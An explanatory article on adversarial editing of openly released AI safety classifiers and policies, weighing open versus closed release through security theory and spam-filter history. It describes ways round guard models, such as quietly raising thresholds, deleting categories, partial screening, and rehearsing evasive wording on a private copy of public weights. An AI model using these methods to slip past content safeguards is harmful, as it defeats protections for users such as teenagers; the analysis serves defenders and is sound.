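# Adversarial Editing of Openly Released Safety Policies and Classifiers

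## What is released and where it can be edited

A guard model is an AI model that judges whether a text or an image breaks a safety policy, the written rules that define what counts as a violation. Companies use guard models to screen what users send to a chatbot or image generator, or what it produces. Since Meta published Llama Guard in December 2023, several developers have released guard models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the learned numbers that make up the model, run the model and change it. Some also release the written rules.

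Open release gives small companies a safeguard that they could not have built. But a company can rewrite the rules, or turn off half of them, and still tell its customers that it runs a well-known safeguard. A third party can upload an altered copy of the model for others to download. Adversarial editing refers to changes like these, as distinct from the ordinary adaptation that the publishers invite.

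### One message through a safeguard

Suppose a homework app for teenagers receives a question about a dangerous stunt circulating online. Before the question reaches the chatbot, the app's code joins it to a policy prompt, which is a safety policy written for a guard model to read and apply at the time of use. This policy might describe dangerous challenges and make an exception for news reports and safety advice. The guard model reads both texts and returns a verdict or a score. If it returns a score, the code compares it with a threshold, the value above which content is blocked. The code then blocks the question, lets it pass or queues it for a human reviewer. The chatbot's answer may go through the same steps before it reaches the user.

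The arithmetic behind a score is short. *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on a guard model from the French company Mistral, describes an input with three fields: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a yes/no question (does this content promote violence?), and the content itself. A language model assigns a number to every word or word fragment that could come next. Shieldstral's scoring step keeps only the numbers for "yes" and "no", call them y and n, and turns them into a score s between 0 and 1, where exp is the exponential function:

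s = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

The report uses a threshold of 0.5. With invented values of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the score is 0.73 and the app blocks the message. If the deployer (the company or person who runs the safeguard in a product) sets the threshold at 0.8, the same message goes through, with no change to the weights or the policy.

Raising a safeguard's threshold increases its miss rate, the share of violating items it lets through, and lowers its false alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags. Both rates can be substantial in models that people use every day. Based on the figures on NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, Meta's in-house tests of its 2025 model, Llama Guard 4, on English chatbot answers gave a miss rate of 31% and a false alarm rate of 11%. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) measured the performance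 of the social network Bluesky's own moderation system on 1,000 randomly drawn posts. The system raised no false alarms but missed about 88% of the posts that human annotators judged unsafe. Only 2.7% of the sample was unsafe, so that miss rate rests on fewer than thirty posts. A high miss rate alone is poor evidence of tampering, since a system can have one without being sabotaged.

### Rules learned from examples, and rules read at the time of use

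Older classifiers have no policy prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual way to build one, in which staff label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy and the classifier learns whatever features distinguish the two groups. The classifier is never given the policy itself, so the developer has to gather new labels and retrain it to change the rules.

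gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released on 29 October 2025, works from the text of the policy. It comes in two sizes, of roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, modify and deploy the model and obliges redistributors to mark the files they changed. Each request carries a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a conclusion along with written reasoning. OpenAI's examples are homely ones. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site could write one on reviews that look fake.

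Changing which rules an older classifier applies takes data, computing time and some skill, but a model that reads its policy only needs the policy's text to be edited. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such models, presents the ideal as organisations adapting a guardrail by editing its policy, without retraining.

OpenAI's report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), measures how well they apply the policies they are given. In an internal test, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI modelled the release, scored 52.2%, and the general-purpose gpt-oss models on which both safeguard models are based scored about 32%. Because one wrong label makes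 the whole answer wrong, 46.3% is a poor guide to the larger model's accuracy under a single policy.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the model, and that reasoning about every item takes a lot of time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute. OpenAI also warns, later in the report, that the model's written reasoning can contain language that does not reflect the policy it received. This matters more for tampering, because an auditor who reads the reasoning cannot be sure which rules were in force.

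Some models accept a policy but do not follow it. Majumdar and colleagues tried Llama Guard on the random Bluesky posts and got an F1 score of 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model that Meta built it from. (F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak explains how ordinary benchmarks can hide this problem. A model may score well because what it learned in training happens to match the rules, and then fail when given different ones. Ponak was writing for ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that hosts a community around open guard models.

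*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for most later safety classifiers. It puts the list of forbidden categories in the model's input, so users can substitute their own. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories violated. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter Google model for images, with three default policies covering sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. Users can write other policies, though Google did not train the model specifically for those.

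By Ponak's count, the vast majority of open safety models that joined ROOST's community or reached developers in 2026 accept a custom policy. Shieldstral runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator handles text and images in 12 languages (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, 2026), and NVIDIA released most of the training data along with the weights. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) reports that Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B returns a score for each of several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. HaloGuard 1.0 is closer to the older design. Sangameswaran, S and Lenin (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026) organised its training examples around a written constitution of 46 policies, so those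 rules shaped the model during training.

### The teen safety policies

A model that reads policies works well only if the policies are well written, and many teams have trouble writing them. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI published a set of policies for teenage users, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and usable with other reasoning models. They cover six risk areas: graphic violent content, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. everyone.ai and Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, advised on the scope and edge cases.

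OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which announced the release, invites developers to adapt the policies to their products, translate them and extend them to other risks. It calls the policies a starting point and says they "do not reflect the full extent of OpenAI's internal policies or safeguards". A company that runs the published prompts unchanged therefore does not have all the safeguards that protect teenagers on ChatGPT, and someone who studies the prompts has not read all of OpenAI's rules.

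Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media hoped in the same announcement that the prompts would set "a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem". That depends on deployers not weakening the policies. The policies are text files that deployers are invited to adapt, and the invitation sets no minimum standard for the adapted versions.

### Why developers release safeguards

Openness lets outsiders check how well a safeguard works. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out that some commercial AI services return no probability with their verdicts, so outside testers cannot compute certain standard accuracy measures. With open weights, testers can read the probability directly. A deployer with its own copy is also less exposed to updates that change the safeguard's behaviour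 without warning.

The other recurring argument is access for small developers. ROOST's *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech* reports that they often lack the means to build safety tools, find that off-the-shelf products do not suit them, and sometimes cannot get those products at all. A free model that can apply any written policy addresses all three problems, and it lets a platform use its own definition of harm instead of OpenAI's or Meta's. Evidence of uptake is limited. The download page for OpenAI's larger model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, has shown 5,595 downloads in a month, but this figure does not show how many developers deployed it.

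ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource "that can never be withdrawn or rolled back". ROOST intends this as a reassurance, and it is one for small platforms, but it also means that OpenAI cannot recall a version if someone finds a serious vulnerability in it.

Developers acknowledge some of the risks of release. Singh and colleagues warn that the examples NVIDIA released for training guard models may also help adversaries work out where the category boundaries lie. OpenAI has kept control of access for the most sensitive material. Its classifier for child sexual abuse material, announced in November 2026, is free, but only organisations that apply and are approved can use it, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Applicants must have a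 way to review flagged content and report it to the American clearing house for such cases.

### The editable parts

A deployer can change a safeguard in six places: the weights, the policy text, the category list, the threshold, the surrounding code and the handling of the verdict.

An editor can change the weights by training the model further or swapping in a different file. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* advertises fine-tuning as a feature that lets users adapt the model for their own purposes. Changing the weights usually takes more skill than the other edits, and the change is hard to spot by eye because the weights are billions of numbers with no readable meaning.

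Policy text is easy to edit, and small edits can have large effects. Mistral trained Shieldstral on instructions with three grades of strictness, from aggressive flagging of subtle harms to flagging only clearly harmful content, so a phrase in the instruction field is meant to shift the verdict. A more detailed policy can also reduce flagging. When Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models Bluesky's detailed rules in addition to bare category names, the share of posts flagged fell by roughly half, and agreement with the human annotators improved. Real policies are also long enough to hide a change in, at about 3,000 words for Bluesky and 26,000 for Meta by the same researchers' count.

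Deployers can also edit the category list. Inan and colleagues wanted Llama Guard to consider only the categories in its input, so they took some training examples, deleted the violated categories from the input and relabelled the examples as safe. If a deployer deletes a category, the model should therefore label content that violates only that category as "safe", as its makers intended. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the paper on an open guardrail platform, describes category lists and thresholds that can change from one request to the next, so two users of the same product may be subject to different safeguards.

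The surrounding code determines what reaches the guard model. Deployers can have Llama Guard 4 screen inputs, outputs or both. According to *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B*, HaloGuard 1.0 screens only user inputs, so a product that relies on it alone never checks the answers. Partial coverage is normal even at leading companies. OpenAI, for example, uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines, because examining everything would cost too much. The same kind of code could send only one message in a hundred to an unmodified copy of gpt-oss-safeguard.

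The last editable part is how the verdict is handled. OpenAI says developers decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions. The HaloGuard page lists allowing, blocking, rerouting, logging and escalating as options. Some models also leave part of the judgement to the deployer. *AdaGuard* (2026), in a survey of the field, describes a guard model called Qwen3Guard that has a middle label, "Controversial", between safe and unsafe, and the deployer must decide how to treat content with that label. If every verdict is only logged and nobody reads the log, the safeguard's miss rate is 100%, however accurate the guard model is.

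### Who edits, and when an edit is adversarial

An attacker who only submits content can edit none of the six parts, but can reword a message and, because the weights are public, test it on a private copy of the model. The deployer can edit all six, usually where outsiders can't see. A redistributor publishes a changed copy of the model or the policy, which can weaken the safeguards of deployers who did not intend this. One person can have two of these roles.

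Downloaders have some protection against altered copies. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes, so a downloader can compare a copy's hash with the one the developer published. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check, ties a file to that holder. Neither shows which file a company's server has loaded. That would require something like attestation, a signed statement from the server's hardware. A matching hash for the weights also does not show whether someone has changed the threshold.

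Most edits are legitimate, including many that loosen a safeguard. For example, when OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns what the real risks are. An edit is adversarial if the editor conceals it from people who rely on the safeguard or makes it in order to let harm through. If a security firm deletes the cybercrime category from a guard model in its research tool, for honest research, and tells its customers, the edit is not adversarial, even though the tool now lets through everything that only that category would have caught. A homework app that advertises OpenAI's teen policies and quietly raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a much smaller change, but that edit is adversarial because the app hides it from people who rely on those policies.

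The definition of adversarial editing excludes carelessness, though a team that mistranslates one exception in a policy may do more damage than an adversarial editor. The definition also depends on what the editor told people and wanted, which may not be clear from the changed files alone.

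## When publishing a defence helps attackers or defenders

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher "should not require secrecy" and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble (translation quoted in Park and Park, 2026, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*). Under what cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The widely used RSA encryption algorithm, for example, has been public since its invention, but an eavesdropper who knows the algorithm still lacks each user's private key.

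*Security by Obscurity*, a 2004 post on the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. First, people can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. Second, if a computer picks the key at random, the defender can calculate how long an attacker would need to guess it, which nobody can do for a design.

Nothing in a guard model meets both conditions. A deployer can easily change the threshold and keep it secret, but it is a single number between 0 and 1, and setting it very low blocks too many harmless messages. An attacker hardly needs to guess it, because a message that scores 0.05 on a public copy of the model will pass under almost any threshold. A deployer could also edit the policy and keep the edits secret, or train the model further and keep the new weights secret. Either change might defeat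 an attack prepared on the public version. But the changed model may share most of the original's mistakes, and no one can calculate the odds that an attack will still work, as a cryptographer can calculate the odds of guessing a key.

A developer that publishes a guard model reveals most of the defence to attackers, but more people can then look for the model's faults and report them.

### Anderson's theorem

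In 2002 Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under idealised conditions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. His proof uses reliability growth theory, which engineers developed to predict how often software fails after a given amount of testing.

Suppose a program has many flaws, and random testing triggers flaw i at an average rate of εᵢ per hour. Testers remove each flaw when they find it, so the chance that flaw i is still there after t hours is exp(−εᵢt). The program's failure rate E is the sum, over all flaws, of each flaw's rate times its chance of having survived:

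E(t) = Σ εᵢ · exp(−εᵢt) ≈ K/t

K is a constant that depends on the code's initial quality. This form comes from the appendix to Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the paper. Its main text omits the first εᵢ, which the result needs.

The 1/t arises because testing removes the easy flaws first. After 1,000 hours, a flaw that shows up every few minutes is almost certainly gone, so it adds almost nothing to the sum. A flaw that shows up once in a million hours is probably still there but adds very little. The largest contributions come from flaws that show up about once in t hours, and no single flaw can add more than about 0.37/t. This limit falls in proportion to 1/t, and with enough flaws of widely varying rates, the whole sum does too.

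Suppose that openness makes every flaw ten times easier to find, that K is 1, and that the defenders test for 10,000 hours. If everyone can read the code, an attacker who then starts looking will need 10,000 hours on average to find a flaw.

If nobody can read the code, the defenders work at a tenth of the speed, and their 10,000 hours remove only the flaws that 1,000 hours would have removed with the code open. An attacker who could read the code would now need just 1,000 hours. But the attacker can't read it either and takes ten times as long, which is 10,000 hours again. Write λ for the factor of ten. The attacker's handicap divides the failure rate by λ, and the defenders' handicap replaces t with t/λ:

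E = K / (λ · t/λ) = K/t

The closed program has more flaws left in it, but each one is harder to find, and the two differences cancel. They cancel only if both sides have the same access:

| Who can read the code | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone | 10,000 hours |
| Nobody | 10,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 100,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 1,000 hours |

Anderson argues that when a company keeps its code closed, outside testers soon contribute far more than its own staff. Tens of thousands of customers trying a test release do far more testing than a few dozen employees, even if λ is 100. The company therefore gains little from being in the "defenders only" row, where it seems to belong because its staff can read the code.

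This reply is weaker for guard models. Customers report software crashes because crashes annoy them, but someone who asks a chatbot for forbidden content and gets it has no reason to complain. So outside users will mostly report false alarms. If the developer's staff do most of the useful testing for misses, keeping the weights private could preserve an advantage that an ordinary software company would lose.

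Published guard models can also end up in the "attackers only" row. Anderson points out that assurance depends on the scrutiny a component actually gets, not the scrutiny it could get. If attackers study a model's weights but the companies that deploy it never test it, publication helps only the attackers.

### Where the symmetry breaks

The theorem assumes that there are enough flaws for statistical methods to apply, that the flaws are independent and identically distributed, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson expected real systems to violate these assumptions, and most of the later paper describes how they do.

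Repair is often slow. Anderson cites research that found IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks used flaws that already had a patch. Vendors may also have reasons to stay quiet about a flaw, such as earlier promises that the product was unbreakable. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publication, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

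Other departures favour openness. Programmers may take more care if they expect strangers to read their code, which lowers K. Users of open software may be better at reporting problems, and hostile outsiders tend to find more flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor. But if the vendor opens the code early, it has many more bugs to fix before reliability returns to where it would have been. Volunteers may also leave the work to each other, and few want to check the boring parts. New features add flaws to open and closed systems alike, so a product that grows quickly may never reach the long-run state the formula describes.

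Flaws can also be related, so publishing one can help people find others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years, and few outsiders had looked at the obscure design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others found many more, and the technology soon became largely ineffective.

The most important departure for guard models is a large number of rare flaws. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each appearing once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 of the million flaws, so the chance that the defender has removed the attacker's flaw is about one in a thousand. If openness speeds up both sides equally, the defender remains just as far behind.

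### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He started from two conflicting slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from computer security experts and "loose lips sink ships" from a Second World War poster. With open-source software, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, and with military secrets the reverse is true. Swire calls cases where both sides gain a lot information sharing, and in the fourth category neither gains much.

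An earlier draft, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains the mechanism with a pit covered in leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser but badly against someone who has seen it before, or whose friends have. Secrecy is therefore worth less when attackers can try often, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Defenders can recover some of secrecy's value by moving the pits, so that old knowledge stops being useful.

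A guard model might screen requests to a public chat service with millions of users, or to one that lets a few vetted laboratories ask a biology model sensitive questions. The second service might get a few dozen requests a day, and its staff could read every one that the guard model flags.

An attacker can open several accounts on the chat service and make thousands of attempts at almost no cost, but has very few attempts at the laboratory service, where one flagged request may lead to a phone call and a second may end the contract.

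The chat service also has to answer quickly, and users learn from each refusal which wordings fail. The laboratory service can hold a request for a day and decline it without giving a reason. It can also give a harmless answer and investigate later, so the attacker may learn nothing. Swire makes the same point about hidden cameras, which, unlike pits, work without revealing themselves, and concludes that surveillance should often stay secret even where firewalls need not. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* objects that it is hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment on the post.

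Chat users can easily share a successful wording by posting it where thousands will see it. Swire noticed that video game players did the same, publishing ways around a game's obstacles almost as soon as the game came out. A laboratory employee, by contrast, would risk exposure by advertising a way past the screen, and would have few people to tell.

Both services can change their defences. The laboratory service could rewrite its policy every week and warn its few customers. If the chat service did this, each change would be more disruptive, because harmless messages that passed one week might be blocked the next for many people.

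Secrecy therefore helps the chat service little and the laboratory service a good deal, as long as attackers have to practise on the live system. Once the weights are published, they no longer have to. In *Security & Obscurity*, an exchange on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) objected to Swire that an attacker can run any program as many times as needed. Swire replied that this does not hold when the program runs on someone else's system. A published guard model can run on the attacker's laptop as well as on the laboratory service's computers. The attacker can fail a thousand times in private, and the first request the service sees may succeed. How often such requests succeed will depend on how closely the private copy matches the real setup, so the service has a reason to write its own policy and keep its choice of model secret.

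### The 2026 dispute over open code

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software, and in 2026 some open-source companies reconsidered publishing their code. On 14 April, the scheduling company Cal.com announced that it would close its code, which had been open for five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet gives security as the only reason and says protecting customer data has to come first. The company kept an open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists.

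Discourse (2026), a maker of forum software, replied that it would keep its source code open. According to the daily.dev summary of its post, co-founder Sam Saffron's main argument is that attackers can still probe a running service and the code it sends to browsers, so closing the source mainly reduces the number of defenders. Discourse runs AI scanners over its code for several days in each release cycle, and AI agents confirm each finding with a failing test before a person looks at it. Saffron also suspected that Cal.com's real motives were commercial. Outsiders can find it hard to separate security motives from commercial ones. Swire (2005), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats security and competition as largely independent reasons for a company to disclose or withhold information.

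Anderson's model makes it easy to see the best argument for Cal.com's position, which is that a company with closed code can run the same AI scanners on it as Discourse does, while attackers cannot. If scanners find most of the vulnerabilities, the company loses less by shutting out human volunteers and moves towards the "defenders only" row of the table.

Park and Park use game theory to argue for openness. In their model, hackers choose which systems to examine, and the first to find a flaw in a system "wins" it. Good hackers report the flaw so it can be fixed, and bad hackers exploit or sell it. Only closed systems cost anything to examine. Suppose examining one takes $10,000 of a person's time, a company pays $5,000 for a report and a criminal buyer pays $100,000. Then only people willing to sell to criminals have a financial reason to look.

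Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, in every equilibrium bad hackers are more likely to win a closed system than an open one, and good hackers are less likely to. Closed systems attract fewer hackers, but this doesn't protect them, because even if an average of only five hackers target a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%. The proof requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free, so the result does not automatically extend to cases where everyone bears a small cost. AI may also weaken the effect by making closed systems easier to examine, which would bring good hackers back to them.

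Some evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 of these organisations with Chinese technology firms that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' disclosed flaws within a month, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points.

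The number of exploited flaws did not change, so that share fell by over half only because disclosures more than doubled. This suggests that publishing the extra flaws gave attackers no measurable help. But defenders had the best tool to themselves, so the study is a poor guide to what happens when everyone has it. Mosk also found that outside researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. As in Park and Park's model, people search for flaws where they expect to find them before others do.

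Other 2026 work is about whether repairs can keep up with discovery. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation as a network with a queue of known flaws. If AI tools find 50 flaws a week that need attention and the staff can fix 40, the backlog passes 500 within a year, and faster discovery makes things worse. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli and Errico (2026) say that open-source projects are especially exposed because AI increases the number of reports without a matching increase in volunteers' capacity to check them and release fixes.

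Open projects also fix their code in public. They often keep a flaw quiet until a patch is ready, but InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues into working attacks before then. By late October, a wave of critical disclosures had become known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise, and expects the rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off.

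This argument is unresolved. Mosk's results favour finding flaws early when a well-funded vendor can fix them, but they provide little evidence about a volunteer project with a long backlog.

### Software flaws and classifier errors

The comparison between software and guard models is also weakest on repair. A programmer who learns of a software flaw can often change a few lines and remove it for every input that triggers it. A guard model can't be repaired this way, because it has learned a boundary between violating and harmless content that may be wrong in a vast number of places. If someone reports a missed message, the developer can add it to the training data, and the retrained model will probably catch that message and some rewordings of it. But the developer can't list the rewordings that still get through, and the retraining may change verdicts on unrelated content.

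This resembles Anderson's million rare flaws, except that a guard model's errors may not be rare. Llama Guard 4 misses 31% of violating answers, so if misses were independent, at least one of five such answers would get through 84% of the time. Anderson's formula describes software that long testing has made fairly reliable, and Llama Guard 4 is far less reliable than that. A high miss rate also makes secrecy less valuable to a public chat service, because an attacker who can try repeatedly will soon get something through whether or not the weights are public.

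Misses are unlikely to be fully independent. One way of disguising a message may work on thousands of different messages, much as the first attacks on the banks' PIN processors led to many others. This helps an attacker who finds the disguise first, but also a developer who hears about it early, since training against one disguise could remove many misses at once. How well such training generalises has to be measured, because it can't be predicted from reliability growth theory.

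Park and Park's result also needs adjusting. In their model, a good hacker who finds the flaw first protects the system from it. The model includes a series of such contests, with a new one starting after each win, but this is of limited help if the supply of misses is practically endless, because a researcher who reports one miss leaves the rest for others to find.

Published policies resemble software more than model weights do, so the case for open scrutiny is stronger for policies. Suppose a policy on dangerous challenges exempts "educational videos" and people start labelling their stunts as educational. A reader can point this out, and the author can fix the sentence in a minute. A guard model that follows its policy well will then apply the new wording to every later message.

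A fix reaches only the people who install it, and copies already downloaded keep their errors. Anderson reports Eric Rescorla's argument that publishing and fixing flaws may do net harm if flaws are numerous and unrelated, because the patched software is hardly safer and the unpatched copies become trivial to attack. Something similar could happen when a developer releases an improved guard model. Anyone can compare its verdicts with the old version's to learn where the old version fails, while some companies are still running it.

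Defenders of open release can argue that secrecy would not prevent any of this, because attackers can probe a secret classifier through its answers. This is largely right for a public chat service, which is why secrecy has so little value there in Swire's model. But probing a live service takes more effort than testing a private copy, and it leaves a record. A service that receives 5,000 variations on one forbidden request from the same account can close the account and use the messages as training data. It can do neither if the attacker tests the variations on a private copy. This advantage of secrecy shrinks if the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts, and it disappears if the service keeps no logs.

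## What happened when spam filter rules were public

The longest record of what attackers do when they can read a content filter's rules comes from email. The best-documented case is SpamAssassin, an open-source program that mail administrators have used since the early 2000s to mark unwanted email. Its developers publish every rule and its point value. The volunteer Apache project that maintains the program still issues regular rule updates and released version 4.0.2 in August 2025.

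### How SpamAssassin scores a message

A typical rule looks for a pattern in a message's text or in its headers, the lines that record the sender, the subject and the route. One rule searches for misspellings of "Viagra". SpamAssassin adds up the scores of all the rules that match and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5.0 by default. Apache SpamAssassin's guide *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes 5.0 as "quite aggressive" and advises internet providers to set the threshold higher.

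A program chooses most of SpamAssassin's rule scores. Volunteers run the rules on their own collections of spam and legitimate mail, and the program looks for the scores that give the fewest errors, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*. Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* gives a target of about one false alarm per 2,500 legitimate messages. Justin Mason, the project's founder, explains in jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* that avoiding false alarms takes priority because most people mind losing a real email much more than seeing a spam message.

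Suppose someone sends an email with the subject "CLAIM YOUR REFUND TODAY". It opens with "Dear Friend" and promises a result that is "100% guaranteed". Many rules have four scores, and Safari Books Online's *Default Scores Assigned* explains that the choice depends on whether the administrator has switched on network lookups and a component that learns from past mail. With both switched on, and if only these three rules match, the scores are:

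| What the rule finds | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Subject entirely in capitals | 0.5 |
| "Dear Friend" | 2.577 |
| "100% guaranteed" | 2.699 |
| Total | 5.776 |

SpamAssassin marks the message as spam. But a sender who has read the score file knows that changing "Dear Friend" to "Hello" lowers the total to 3.199, well under the threshold, while fixing only the capitals leaves it at 5.276, still over it. Without the file, the sender would have to find this out by sending test messages.

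### The project's case for publishing

Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* concedes that publishing a rule alerts some spammers, especially more skilled ones such as phishing gangs, but argues that many others pay no attention. One old rule matches the phrase "My Wife, Jody", from a chain letter already circulating in the 1990s. Although the rule was public for many years, people kept sending the letter word for word.

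The developers also point out that most spammers don't write the software that sends their mail. A rule that recognises a quirk of that software keeps working until the software's maker notices, fixes the quirk and gets the new version to customers. This can take several months, and many spammers keep using old versions for years. Publishing a rule also lets more people test it, which is useful because a rule that looks excellent on one person's mail often has weaknesses on other people's.

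Their last argument is about a secret filter. Some years earlier, after the release of an open system that let mail servers share fingerprints of known spam, spammers had begun adding strings of random text to their messages. Random text changes a message's fingerprint, so the developers assumed that spammers were trying to defeat the open systems. They later learned from the documentation for a piece of spamming software that it added the text to get past a similar but secret system at AOL, then a very large email provider. Spammers had apparently worked out how AOL's system behaved by trial and error, perhaps with test accounts.

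This is an anecdote about one program's documentation, told by people who had already chosen openness. It shows that spammers could get around a secret filter without seeing its code, but not how long they took. If they took a year, secrecy gave AOL a year of protection.

### The life of one rule

In 2005, the developers were discussing how long a rule could stay effective once it was public, and Mason looked up the history of one called MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, on jmason.ie, describes the rule as recognising a certain format for the line that separates the parts of an email. It matched 17.46% of the project's spam collection and no legitimate mail.

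A contributor proposed the rule on 15 May 2004, and it entered the public code the next day. It reached ordinary users in mid-September with version 3.0.0. Mason plotted how many spam messages the rule matched in each two-hour window from January 2004 to May 2005. Matches should have dropped from late May if spammers were following the public code, or from September if they reacted only to releases.

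The rule's effectiveness stayed about the same over the four months before the release. It declined a little more afterwards, but very slowly, and in May 2005 the rule still caught a good portion of spam. Mason suspected that many spammers were using pirated copies of their sending software and couldn't get updates. He also thought SpamAssassin was a less tempting target than AOL.

Mason chose this rule to show that some very successful rules last, so it is close to a best case. A typical rule may have lost effectiveness much faster. The rule Mason chose also detects a trait of the sending software, which a spammer can't change by rewording the message. It was still in use sixteen years later. Apache SpamAssassin's score file, in a version with comments from 2021, gives it 1.373 points.

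### Six releases and twelve years of spam

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) studied whole sets of rules. They ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2,223,353 spam messages that trap addresses had collected between 1998 and 2010. They switched off every rule that looks up the sender on a blocklist, because old copies of the lists weren't always available. Then they checked which release had the most matching rules for each message.

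Release 3.2.0, which came out in January 2007, was the best match for over 65% of the spam from 2006 but under 30% of the spam from 2007. Every release except the oldest, which had no earlier release to be compared with, did best on spam from the year before it appeared. Calais Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers start dropping their tactics as soon as a new release detects them.

The fall from 65% to 30% overstates how much worse the filter got. A release stops being the best match when another release matches one more rule, even if both would still block the message. The comparison on 2007 spam also included release 3.3.0, whose developers had two more years of spam to work from.

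Spammers sometimes reacted little to the filter's rules. The first three releases recognised at most 7% of one group of messages, which made up about 36% of the total, while 3.2.0 and 3.3.0 recognised about 99% of it. Such messages became the most common kind of spam around 2004 and still made up almost half of spam in 2010, three years after a free filter became able to catch nearly all of them. Most releases easily recognised another group, probably advertisements that named their drugs without disguise, but it still accounted for about a fifth of spam in 2010.

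Some spam techniques became less common and others became more common. Subject lines written entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin began to detect them. Subject lines with illegal characters rose from 1% of spam to 5%.

### Extinction and coexistence

Pu and Webb had named these two patterns in a 2006 study, *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*. Extinction meant that use of a technique declined to zero or nearly zero during the study, and coexistence meant that spammers kept using a technique until the end of the study even though filters detected it. They called techniques that fluctuated too much to fit either pattern complex.

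Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), repeated the study with 169,274 messages that reached South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007. Both teams used SpamAssassin's rules as the list of techniques to track:

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Coexistence | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complex | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

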